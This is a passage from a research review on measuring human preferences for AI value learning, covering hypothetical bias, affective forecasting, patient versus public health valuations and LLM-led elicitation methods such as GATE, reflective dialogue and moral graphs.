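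The 18.6% figure is also hard to reconcile with the more detailed results. The team simulated panels of five annotators and compared their majority verdicts. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms contains 150 requests, so 17 is about 11%, but the two counts add up to 28, or nearly 19%, so the 18.6% figure may combine them. Small panels also disagree by chance when opinion is evenly divided, so interpreting these counts requires knowing how many verdicts change after removing a random half of the annotators.

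Some people in the study gave very different scores to identical replies, and the results for the reactor requests suggest that wording can affect judgements of harm. The study provides much weaker evidence about how many annotators lack preferences or which ones a developer should remove.

A better test of wording would also measure how often people change their answers when the wording stays the same. In the kidney survey, the researcher could ask everyone about the same pair twice, some time apart, and give a randomly chosen half of the respondents a new wording the second time. If 20% of people who see the original wording again change their answer, compared with 30% of those who see the new one, the new wording adds about 10 percentage points. If most of the additional changes favour the same patient, the wording probably pushes people towards that patient. If they favour both patients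 equally, interviews could reveal whether respondents understood the two versions differently. Repeating questions need not be expensive. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

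## Comparing hypothetical answers with real choices and experience

Consistency tests compare a person's answers only with her other answers. A researcher can also compare them with what she does, and how she feels, when the situation is real. Suppose a woman on a kidney waiting list says that she would accept a kidney from an elderly donor and that a transplant would change her life completely. When the hospital offers her one, she turns it down. The next year she accepts a different kidney, and her life improves, but less than she expected. She was wrong about both what she would choose and how the outcome would feel, though people can make either mistake without the other.

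### How large is hypothetical bias?

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would choose or pay and what they do when the choice has real consequences. Most of the evidence concerns money. Researchers typically ask one group how much they would pay for a product, have another group buy it with real money, and divide the average stated amount by the average real one. A ratio of 1.5 means that people overstated by 50% on average. The definitions collected in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) differ on what counts as real. Some refer to choices in actual markets, and others to any choice with economic incentives.

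The people who pay also need a reason to reveal the most they would pay. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes a lottery that provides one. Each participant names her maximum, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her maximum, she has to buy the product at that price. Otherwise she can't buy it. Suppose it is worth $8 to her. If she says $10 and the price is $9, she pays more than the product is worth to her. If she says $6 and the price is $7, she misses a bargain. Her best answer is therefore $8.

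In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 studies and concluded that people overstate values by a factor of about three when answering hypothetically. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, included only studies that used the same procedure for the stated and the real amounts. The average ratio of stated to real amounts was still 2.6, but the median was only 1.35 because a few studies had very high ratios. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, found a similar pattern in a larger set.

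| Data | Comparisons | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 | 3.52 |
| Atozou and colleagues, all | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 | 2.44 |
| Atozou and colleagues, no remedy for the bias | 291 | 2.52 | 1.58 | 2.91 |
| Atozou and colleagues, some remedy | 171 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.94 |

The ratios in Murphy and colleagues' data run from 0.76 to 25.08, so some groups said they would pay less than others actually paid. Schmidt and Bijmolt, who looked only at consumer goods, found such understatement in 16 of 115 comparisons and put the average overstatement at just 21%. Part of the difference arises because Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of a few huge values. If one study finds a ratio of 2 and another 0.5, the ordinary average is 1.25, but averaging the logarithms gives a ratio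 of 1.

The common claim that people say they will pay twice what they really pay describes the mean across studies. A typical study finds an overstatement of perhaps 20% to 60%, and some find almost none. In *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment*, Aoki and Akai (2022) estimated how much people in Japan would pay for mandarin oranges with a smaller carbon footprint. In the laboratory, the estimate was 0.53 yen per gram of carbon when participants chose for real and 0.52 yen when they answered hypothetically.

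Reviews disagree about which surveys researchers should correct, and by how much, when they cannot observe real payments. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options or prices than when they named an amount, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 11% more overstatement when researchers inferred amounts from choices between products than when they asked for them directly. The two comparisons differ, since Murphy and colleagues also counted simple yes-or-no questions as choices. According to Atozou and colleagues, earlier reviews also disagreed about students and about whether the bias is smaller for private goods, such as food, than for public goods, such as a clean river.

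If everyone overstated every value by the same factor, a learner could still rank outcomes correctly. But Murphy and colleagues found that the bias grows with the stated amount. By one of their calculations, $10 needs almost no correction, while $32.50 should be halved. If someone says one improvement is worth $32.50 to her and another $10, the first appears 3.25 times as important, but the corrected ratio is only about 1.6. Their figures for small amounts are hard to reconcile, because in another of their calculations people overstate by a factor of 1.84 at $7.18. The bias could lead reward models trained on willingness to pay, like Whitfill and Slocum's, to give too much weight to the largest improvements.

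### When the truth is the best answer

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves think economists have drawn the wrong lesson from such comparisons. In *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions* (2007), they ask how a rational person would answer a survey. If she believes her answer could affect something she cares about, the question is consequential, and she should use her answer to get the result she wants.

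Suppose an agency asks residents whether it should clean up a lake and charge every household a fixed amount. Let v be what the clean lake is worth to one resident, t the charge, and π the amount by which her "yes" raises the chance that the agency goes ahead. Her expected gain from saying yes is

π × (v − t)

If the lake is worth $30 to her, the charge is $20 and π is one in a thousand, she gains one cent on average by saying yes. If the lake is worth only $15 to her, she loses half a cent on average. π changes the size of the gain or loss but not its sign, so her best answer is the truthful one however small π is. If π is exactly zero, every answer leaves her equally well off, and economic theory makes no prediction.

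Carson, Groves and List (2014) tested this theory in *Consequentiality* with a field experiment in which people voted on whether to provide a public good. The results fitted the theory's predictions. They argue that the many experiments with purely hypothetical questions reveal little about surveys that could influence a decision.

Respondents can have a reason to misreport even when their answers affect the outcome. Suppose a charity asks whether people would donate to clean a lake. Someone who wants it clean has an incentive to say yes even if she wouldn't donate, because a yes makes a campaign more likely and she can let others pay when it starts. A shopper has an incentive to say she would buy a new product, because a favourable survey may bring it to market and she can decide later whether to buy it. With three or more options, a respondent may name her second favourite because her favourite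 has no chance. Carson and Groves would expect stated donations and purchases to exceed real ones even if people knew exactly what they wanted.

The same problem can arise when a developer averages ratings. Suppose ten users rate how cautious an assistant should be, from 0 to 100, and the developer sets it to the average. One user wants 60 and expects the other nine to average 40. If she answers honestly, the average is 42, but if she answers 100, it is 46, which is closer to what she wants. If the developer used the median instead, she would gain nothing by exaggerating, because 60 and 100 are both above the others' typical answer.

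An anonymous kidney survey usually falls outside the theory because respondents know their answers won't affect any patient. They have no incentive to think carefully, but their answers still have some value because many people answer conscientiously out of habit or courtesy.

### Warnings, certainty ratings and consequences

Researchers commonly try to reduce hypothetical bias by warning people about it, asking how sure they are of their answers, or telling them that the results will matter. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) compared these remedies across 132 studies, and *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) reports how much each one reduced the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. The last column applies each reduction to someone who says $20 but would really pay $10.

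| Remedy | Reduction in the gap | The $20 answer becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Warning script | 41% | $15.90 |
| Stressing that answers matter | 95% | $10.50 |
| Certainty rating | 99% | $10.10 |

A warning script, which economists call cheap talk, tells people that respondents often overstate what they would pay and asks them to answer as if the payment were real. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor introduced it in 1999. Their version described the bias, suggested why it happens and explained why it matters. Later researchers have shortened it considerably. Only 10% of the 172 articles reviewed in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) used all three parts. The scripts were clearly effective in only three of the 12 tests that the review examined closely, and four other tests had mixed results.

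Even some of the successes are weak evidence. In one of the three, Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues found that people who read a script said they would pay less for many features of chicken and beef than people who didn't. But both groups gave hypothetical answers. A script with a warning that people are probably overstating what they would pay will tend to lower their answers even if they weren't overstating, so the lower answers need not be more accurate.

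Researchers can use certainty ratings to adjust hypothetical answers afterwards. They ask people who say they would buy a product how sure they are, and count an unsure "yes" as a "no". *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias using Follow-up Certainty Statements* (Blomquist, Blumenschein and Johannesson, 2009) compared such answers with actual purchases. The hypothetical answers matched the purchases only when the researchers treated a "yes" as a "no" unless the person's certainty was near 10 on a scale from 1 to 10.

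Researchers can change the result a lot by choosing a different cutoff. Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would buy a product, 40 of them with a certainty of at least 8 and 28 with a certainty of 10. If 30 people would really buy it, a cutoff of 10 comes close, but researchers can't know that without data on real purchases. *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (Penn and Hu, 2023) found that certainty ratings reduce the bias more than warning scripts do and can overcorrect it.

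This method also depends on knowing the direction of the error. When a payment is hypothetical, people are more likely to give a false yes than a false no, so it makes sense to doubt only the yeses. In the kidney survey, there is no similar reason to change an unsure "Patient A" to "Patient B". A learner should instead treat an unsure answer as weaker evidence that the person prefers the patient they chose.

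Stressing to respondents that their answers matter follows directly from Carson and Groves's argument. But respondents have to believe it, and some later studies cast doubt on whether adding a sentence to the introduction is enough. The claim also has to be true, so a researcher who will only publish an article cannot honestly tell people that their answers will decide who gets a kidney. A developer who will train a system on the answers can say so, and should then check whether the format rewards exaggeration.

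### Real and imagined moral choices

Researchers can rarely make a moral dilemma real, but Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) did so with mice in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Students first answered online questions about dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A week or two later, in a laboratory, they saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The machine would give the five mice a painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but the students did not know this. Other students only imagined the situation and said what they would do.

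In the real version, 16% of students let the five mice take the shock, compared with 34% in the imagined version. The students' earlier answers to the hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the real button, but did predict some of what they felt and thought about the decision.

The comparison of 16% with 34% is fair because both groups faced the same dilemma, but it cannot show which students would have acted differently from their answers. The failed prediction does concern the same students, but it compares their views about killing people with their treatment of mice. Someone can consistently refuse to kill one person to save five and still think it right to shock one mouse instead of five. Students who suspected a trick were also, in effect, answering a hypothetical question.

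Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, objected that the experiment was not the first of its kind and that it had changed both the victims and the harm. In another commentary, Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt argued that the data were too limited to establish that earlier answers predict real behaviour less well than they predict imagined behaviour. A single button press reveals little about a person, so even a good questionnaire might fail to predict it. The experiment is good evidence that making a dilemma real can change what people choose, but much weaker evidence that hypothetical answers are useless.

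Bostyn suggested in Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018) that people answering a hypothetical question can pick whatever is most socially acceptable because they won't have to live with the consequences, whereas in real life they face more pressure to do the right thing. He added that students who had pressed the button often seemed apologetic afterwards.

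In a 2012 study, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues let people keep money at the cost of electric shocks to someone else. People who faced the real choice kept more money than people asked hypothetically said they would. Real stakes made people more selfish about money but led people to protect the greater number of mice, so no single correction would fit both experiments. When the researchers described the situation in more detail, the hypothetical answers moved closer to the real choices. This suggests that some of the gap arises because people given a short description imagine a situation unlike the one they would face.

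### How people expect an outcome to feel

Someone may choose exactly as she said she would and still be wrong about how the result will feel. Psychologists call predictions of one's own future feelings affective forecasts. In 1998, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure. They compared the predictions with reports from former assistant professors whose tenure had already been decided. The forecasters expected a denial to make them much less happy for about five years, but those who had been denied tenure were not much less happy than those who had received it.

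Gilbert and Wilson concluded that people overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them, partly because they underestimate how well they will come to terms with bad news. People also think only about the event and forget that friends, work and weather will affect their mood too. However, the study compared different people, so some of the gap may reflect differences between those still waiting and those who had already heard.

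In 2012, Linda Levine and colleagues argued that much of the apparent error in people's predictions of their feelings came from the questions. If researchers ask a voter how happy she will be if her candidate loses, she is likely to say how she will feel about the defeat, perhaps 2 out of 9. After the election, they ask how happy she is in general, and she says 6. Both answers may be correct, because they answer different questions. When Levine and colleagues asked about feelings towards the event both times, people predicted the strength of their feelings accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the critics had reviewed too little of the literature and that people do overestimate how strongly they will feel.

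A 2019 study by Heather Lench, Levine and colleagues supports part of each position. It followed 643 students through an exam result and 706 Americans through the 2016 presidential election. People predicted fairly well how intensely they would feel about the event. They were worse at predicting how often they would feel that emotion and how the event would affect their general mood, and they overestimated the effect on mood more as time passed.

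Survey questions should therefore specify which feeling they refer to. People seem to answer "How would you feel when you thought about having lost your job?" better than "How would a typical day feel a year after you lost your job?" Neither question measures everything a person cares about, since someone may reasonably want to know a truth that will make her less happy.

### People who live with an illness and people who imagine it

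Healthy people usually rate life with a serious illness or disability lower than people who have it. In 2005, for example, Jason Riis and colleagues gave dialysis patients and similar healthy people small computers that asked about their mood at intervals over a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people expected dialysis to make them much less happy.

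Patients can also be wrong about their own quality of life. Dylan Smith and colleagues questioned people before and after a kidney transplant. Their quality of life improved, but by less than they had predicted, and afterwards they remembered life before the transplant as worse than they had reported at the time. A patient who says the transplant changed everything may be comparing her new life with a past she remembers as worse than it was.

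The gap between patients and other people could have several explanations. Patients may really adapt, by learning to manage the illness and finding activities they can still enjoy. Healthy people may think only about the needles and the hours in the clinic. Patients may also use the scale differently, so that "good" means "good for someone on dialysis". And some may have come to care less about things they can no longer do. Adapted preferences of this kind led Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to doubt that preferences are a suitable target. Peter Ubel and colleagues found that healthy people rated life with a disability higher after thinking about how feelings change with time, so part of the gap probably exists because healthy people overlook adaptation.

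Adaptation is often incomplete. Richard Lucas used surveys that followed people in Germany and Britain for years before and after they became disabled, and found that their life satisfaction fell and recovered little. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between patients and other people, because it compares people's answers with their own earlier ones.

Which treatment looks better can depend on who is asked. Suppose healthy people value a year on dialysis at 0.6 of a healthy year, and patients value it at 0.8. The table shows the benefit of two treatments, measured in healthy years.

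| Treatment | Using healthy people's value | Using patients' value |
|---|---|---|
| Replace ten years on dialysis with ten healthy years | 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 | 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 |
| Add ten years of life on dialysis | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 |

Patients' higher ratings make extending their lives look more valuable and curing their illness look less valuable. An advocate for patients could therefore prefer either set of values, depending on the treatment under discussion.

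Patients know what their illness is like, which is a strong reason to ask them. But they may have forgotten what they lost or lowered their expectations, and those who found the illness unbearable may have died. Healthy people know what full health is like and may have to pay for the treatment, but they often imagine the illness inaccurately. Former patients have experienced both, but asking them doesn't settle whose values to use. In a study of people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, former patients gave the condition a lower value than current patients did, although the two groups were about equally happy.

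It is safer for a learner to keep the ratings separate and use each for what it can inform. Patients' reports are better evidence of what daily life on dialysis is like. But how much a good mood should count against losing the freedom to travel is a question of values, and having the illness does not make a patient's answer authoritative for everyone else.

### Is the real choice the better standard?

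Measuring hypothetical bias as an error assumes that the real choice is right. There is a good case for this, because someone who has to pay thinks about what else the money could buy and cannot earn a reputation for generosity just by ticking a box. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* cites some studies in which amounts from experiments with real incentives predicted market behaviour better than hypothetical amounts did. It also found that an irrelevant number influenced prices only when nobody had to pay. This conflicts with Ariely and colleagues' experiment, in which such a number affected offers that students might have had to honour, so real payment does not reliably remove the influence.

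A real choice can also be a worse guide to what someone wants than a hypothetical one. In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week, then let them choose again when the snacks arrived. Far more people took an unhealthy snack then than had asked for one in advance. Both choices were about real food, so hypothetical bias cannot explain the change. A system that treated the last choice as the true preference would give some workers unhealthy snacks they would rather not be given.

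Money and pressure distort real choices in other ways. A poor patient who doesn't buy a drug may need it more than a rich one who does. A relative who agrees to donate a kidney while the family watches may have answered more honestly in an anonymous survey the year before. The laboratory choices that serve as the standard have similar problems. Wuyang Hu, Penn's co-author, told Crane that participants sometimes know someone is observing them.

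Real choices are clearly a better standard than hypothetical answers for predicting what people will do. For learning what people want, real choices deserve more weight when the person knew the product, had time to decide, bore the cost herself and could afford either option. A researcher who wants to overrule a real choice needs evidence, beyond disliking the result, that the choice was distorted. People's efforts to restrain themselves are one good kind of evidence. For example, an office worker who asks a colleague to hide the chocolate is also making a real choice, and it supports her answer from the week before.

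### Outcomes that nobody has experienced

A value learner has to consider some outcomes that nobody has chosen or experienced, such as a much longer human life or a society in which nobody needs to work. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that certain experiences both teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and change what she cares about. A person considering such an experience therefore cannot work out beforehand how much she would value the outcome, and if she later approves of it, that may be because the experience changed her.

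A researcher can still look for people who have experienced part of the outcome. Retired people, heirs and the long-term unemployed have all lived without working, for different reasons and with different incomes. If the unemployed are unhappy and the retired are not, the loss of income or status may matter more than the loss of work. These comparisons are imperfect because none of these groups has lived in a society where everyone stopped working.

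Other people's reports can be more useful than imagination. In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a short date with a man more accurately when they knew how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him than when they had his photograph and profile. Short trials can also help. People could live under a new arrangement for a month and compare their experience with what they predicted, though a month shows little about adaptation over ten years.

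Researchers can also use familiar outcomes to estimate how wrong people are likely to be about unfamiliar ones. If people's stated values for familiar outcomes range from 0.8 to 4 times the values they later reveal, the uncertainty about an unfamiliar outcome should be at least that wide. A system that learns from such answers should prefer steps that people can reverse, and ask them again after each step.

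## Helping people give more considered answers

The tests in earlier sections find problems in answers people have already given. Researchers have also tried to improve the answers by interviewing people, discussing examples with them or teaching them how to answer. A respondent who has rushed through 60 pairs of patients might answer more usefully after a 15-minute conversation about what she cares about. But the conversation might also give her new views, and a record of it would then predict her next answers very well.

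### An interview by a language model

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model interviews a person and then predicts her judgements. It works as follows:

1. The researchers tell the model what to find out, such as when the person thinks it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.
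2. The model writes a question, taking all her previous answers into account. In one version the questions are open-ended, in another they have yes-or-no answers, and in a third the model invents a specific case for her to judge.
3. She replies in her own words, and the interview continues for five minutes.
4. A model reads the transcript and estimates the probability that she will say "yes" to each of a set of new cases.
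5. She judges the same cases, and the researchers compare her answers with the estimates.

Each of the 388 participants used one method on one topic. They judged 28 situations in which someone steals bread, said which of 16 articles they would like to read, or decided which of 54 strings looked like valid email addresses. Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed, and some in the article task labelled existing articles. GPT-4 generated the questions and the predictions.

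The score was the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. If the model put the chance of a "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 if the answer was yes and 0.2 if it was no. Li and colleagues measured the improvement after every minute, so methods that learned quickly did better. Open-ended questions beat the written paragraph on questions about articles and email addresses and matched it on questions about stolen bread. The advantage was less often statistically significant when they compared only the scores after the full five minutes, so part of the benefit of an interview is speed.

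People who wrote a paragraph describing their preferences tended to overestimate how much it covered. After they saw the test cases, their average rating of its coverage, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for paragraphs about articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for paragraphs about stolen bread. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". An interviewer can raise such cases while people are still describing their preferences, and participants found being interviewed no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

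The interviewer also affects what gets recorded. In a trial with Mixtral, an open model, as the interviewer, a participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction. After more than ten exchanges on this theme, the participant asked to talk about running instead, and Mixtral asked about running as preparation for disasters. As a result, the transcript contains very little about running, though it covers the participant's views on emergency shelters at length.

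Li and colleagues measured how well they could predict answers that participants gave minutes after the interview, and they report no retest after that. Participants could also look back at the transcript while they judged the test cases. They were told to follow their intuition wherever it conflicted with the transcript, but the researchers could not check whether they did. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from participants trying to agree with what they had just said.

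### Reflecting on examples

Some people find it easier to react to an example than to describe what they want. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that uses both reactions and descriptions. In their main study, participants watched an agent gather apples in a small grid of orchards, some of which belonged to other agents, and judged whether it behaved respectfully.

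1. A program groups the recorded behaviours by similarity and shows the participant a typical one from each group. She says whether it is respectful and why.
2. A language model suggests which features she seems to be using and lists others she could consider. She explains which of them matter to her.
3. If this changes her view, she goes back and revises her judgements.
4. The model estimates the probability p that she would call each of a further set of behaviours respectful. It asks her about the one with the greatest uncertainty, U = 1 − |p − (1 − p)|. For example, U is 0.2 when p is 0.9, and 0.9 when p is 0.55.
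5. The model uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviours as she would, and so serves as her personal reward model.

A second study used self-driving car accidents adapted from the Moral Machine. In both studies, participants labelled 50 new cases after the dialogue, and Blair and colleagues tested each method on 20 of them. They compared the system with a version that used explained examples but no reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained only on labels.

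| | Respectful behaviour (21 people) | Self-driving cars (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

(The first column gives the average of the accuracy on respectful and on disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%.)

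Reflection added 9 percentage points in one study and 12 in the other. The second study had only nine people, so its true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. The dialogue was most useful where people disagreed, as they did about respect. They used 12 different features to judge it, and a network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance.

For the car dilemmas, labelling more cases worked better than the dialogue. Participants took 18 and a half minutes on average for the dialogue and just under 12 minutes to label 50 cases, so 30 labels would take about seven minutes. A network trained on 30 labels was 14 points more accurate than the reward model based on the dialogue. Participants may have labelled faster because they had just thought the dilemmas through, but the difference is large enough that a researcher should try plain labelling first when the cases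 have a few clear features.

The gain from reflection is also hard to interpret because participants labelled the new cases after the dialogue. In interviews afterwards, several told Blair and colleagues that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. Seven of the 21 people in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, went back to revise their judgements. Suppose a participant at first cares only whether the blue agent stays in its own orchard. In the dialogue she is asked whether picking up garbage matters, decides that it does, and labels the new cases accordingly. Because the full conversation contains her new definition and the version without the dialogue has much less evidence of it, the full version will predict her labels better whether the dialogue helped her notice something she already valued or gave her the idea. Labels from before the dialogue,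 or from a month later, could help distinguish these explanations, but the study reports neither.

### Asking what people attend to

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) interview people about the criteria behind their choices. They count a criterion as a value only if it matters to the person beyond the choice itself. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a personal conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

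Their method, moral graph elicitation, has five steps:

1. The participant picks a question that someone might ask ChatGPT, such as what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do.
2. GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider in its reply and what the participant pays attention to in such choices. If she answers with a slogan or a rule, it may ask what good the rule protects, when she has lived by it, or whom she admires for doing so.
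3. GPT-4 summarises her answers on a "values card", which lists what to attend to. If another participant's card seems to express the same value, the system shows her that card instead. She can ask for changes.
4. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. The participant reads three of them and says whether each person became wiser.
5. Where a majority agrees, the system records that one value is wiser than the other in that context. All these comparisons together form the moral graph.

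One value counts as wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, either because the first makes clear what was important about the second or because it balances the second with further concerns. The system ranks the cards using PageRank, an algorithm first developed for ranking web pages. A card gains more from beating a card that has itself beaten others.

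Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and the result was a graph of 85 values and 100 comparisons. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented. Participants also saw their card placed between one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and 89% agreed that its position was fair. An appendix describes the same 89% as endorsing the winning value over their own, which is a stronger claim.

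These results measure satisfaction and endorsement. The study did not test whether a card predicts how its owner would judge a new reply from ChatGPT, and it reports no retest. It did check whether cards apply beyond the question that prompted them. Participants judged a card suitable for their own question 38.3% of the time when it was written for a different question, and 38.2% of the time when it was written for the same one. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise, but cards vague enough to suit almost any question would produce the same result.

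One published transcript shows how much an interviewer can influence the outcome. A woman began by saying that abortion is murder. GPT-4 asked about her own life, and she described a time when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. Her card said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs, and did not mention abortion. She objected that this could mean encouraging people to follow religions she considers false. When GPT-4 asked whether she was satisfied, she said no. It then asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians". GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript shows no change to the card.

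Klingefjord and colleagues present the conversation as an example of finding the value beneath an ideological statement. She did say that consulting the Bible guides her decisions, which supports that reading. But she may also have meant what she said at the start, and the card could not record it because it was designed to leave out verdicts on political questions. GPT-4 also told her that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with other users, which is hard to reconcile with a method that pools everyone's cards into a shared target.

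The stories raise a similar problem, because GPT-4 writes them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that nobody yet knows how much. A researcher could find out by reversing some of the stories. Participants agreed that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser. GPT-4 could also write about a parent who encourages curiosity, sees that her son never finishes anything, and learns the value of discipline. If most people who read either story say that the parent became wiser, their votes depend more on the story than on the values it compares.

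### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

A learner has to assume some preference model, which describes how people turn what they value into answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the assumed model, rather than looking for a model that fits people better.

Their participants compared short routes in a delivery game. Suppose that a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal, and that it starts six moves from the goal. The best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44 points. Here are two invented routes of three moves each:

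| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| What the vehicle does | Moves away from the goal and collects two coins | Moves towards the goal |
| Points collected so far | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 9 | 3 |
| Best total it can still reach | −1 − 9 + 50 = 40 | −3 − 3 + 50 = 44 |
| Shortfall from 44 (regret) | 4 | 0 |

The most common preference model, partial return, assumes that people compare the points collected so far. A leads by 2 points, so by the Bradley–Terry formula people should choose A about 88% of the time. The regret model assumes that they compare the shortfalls. B's shortfall is smaller by 4, so they should choose A only about 2% of the time. A learner that assumes partial return will therefore misread people who chose B because it was the better decision.

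The team tested three ways of influencing people's answers. They displayed the relevant number beside each path, taught people to calculate it, or changed only the question. For the third method, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage answers based on partial return, or which path reflected better decision-making to encourage answers based on regret. The control group said which path they preferred.

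| Method | People per group | Answers moved towards partial return? | Answers moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then ask about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant effect |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Another possible reason is that the control group's answers already fitted regret fairly well. In a further experiment with a game that included chance, a question designed to encourage a third preference model moved people significantly towards regret instead. Researchers therefore can't assume that rewording a question will have the intended effect.

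In most cases, the learner also recovered a better reward function from the influenced answers. The exception was the group that learned to calculate partial return and then answered questions about the same game. Their answers fitted the model better than the control group's, but the learner recovered a worse reward function from them. The team attributes this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from such answers. The experiments measured how well the answers fitted a model and how good the recovered reward function was. The team does not report testing whether the training's effects last.

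Whether this corrects errors or imposes the model on people depends on what the researchers already know. In these experiments, every participant learned the scoring rules before answering, so the researchers knew what the answers were supposed to convey. If someone chose Route A because she misunderstood whether to count the rest of the journey, a clearer question would correct an error. The researchers say their methods leave people's underlying rewards unchanged. But they had assigned those rewards themselves, so the results can't show how the same training would affect a person's own values.

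Respondents in the kidney survey answer from their own values. Suppose a researcher assumes that each dependent adds a fixed weight, and trains respondents to count dependents that way. A respondent who used to care only whether a patient had any dependents now favours a patient with three over a patient with one. Her answers fit the model better, but only because she has learned a rule that she may not accept. The better fit is also not evidence for the model, because the training was designed to produce it.

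Researchers can reasonably tell respondents what a question covers, for example by asking them to judge a whole route, including where it leaves the vehicle. But telling them how much each feature should count answers part of the question for them. The two wordings in the delivery game fall somewhere between these cases, because respondents are answering a different question in each. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer. With a lottery, for example, answers based on partial return would show that winning is better than losing, and answers based on regret would show that buying the ticket was a bad decision. A learner could use both facts.

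### When the conversation produces the view

None of these studies shows that people keep the views they express:

| Method | Prediction of new answers | Satisfaction | Later retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | Yes, in the same session | Ratings of effort and coverage | None reported |
| Reflective dialogue | Yes, in the same session | Interviews about the experience | None reported |
| Moral graph | Not tested | Feeling represented, fairness of the result | None reported |
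| Training towards a preference model | Fit to the chosen model | Not a main outcome | None reported |

A guided conversation may produce the view it records, and accurate predictions from the transcript don't rule this out. If the interviewer persuades a respondent that working hours should count, the transcript will mention working hours and she will consider them in her next few judgements. More effective persuasion would therefore make the predictions more accurate. The respondent's satisfaction doesn't rule it out either, since people are often pleased with a view they have just been helped to reach.

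Blair and colleagues assume that people construct preferences in unfamiliar situations and want them to do so carefully, so they would not regard every such change as a fault. If a respondent has never thought about why a patient waited so long, asking about it can improve her judgement. The objection is more serious when a different but equally reasonable conversation would have led her to a different conclusion. Partly for this reason, Armstrong, who accepts that questions can create preferences, keeps his questions short, but this gives people little chance to reflect.

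To check whether the interviews influenced people's preferences, Li and colleagues compared the share of people who said "yes" to each test case after an interview with the share who said "yes" after writing a paragraph. The shares were similar, and the team concluded that the interviews had not shifted people's preferences. This is good evidence against a large shift in one direction. But on the topic of stolen bread, they compared 91 interviewed people with 30 who had written a paragraph. With groups of that size, chance alone could produce a difference of about 20 percentage points on a case that divides people evenly, which is enough to hide a moderate effect.

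GPT-4 asked each person different questions, so it may also have made some people stricter about theft and others more lenient without changing the average. Writing a paragraph may change people's views too, in which case neither group's answers show what people thought beforehand. To measure changes within individuals, a researcher could ask people to judge some cases before the interview. Only a randomly chosen half should do this, because some people will stick to their first answers to seem consistent.

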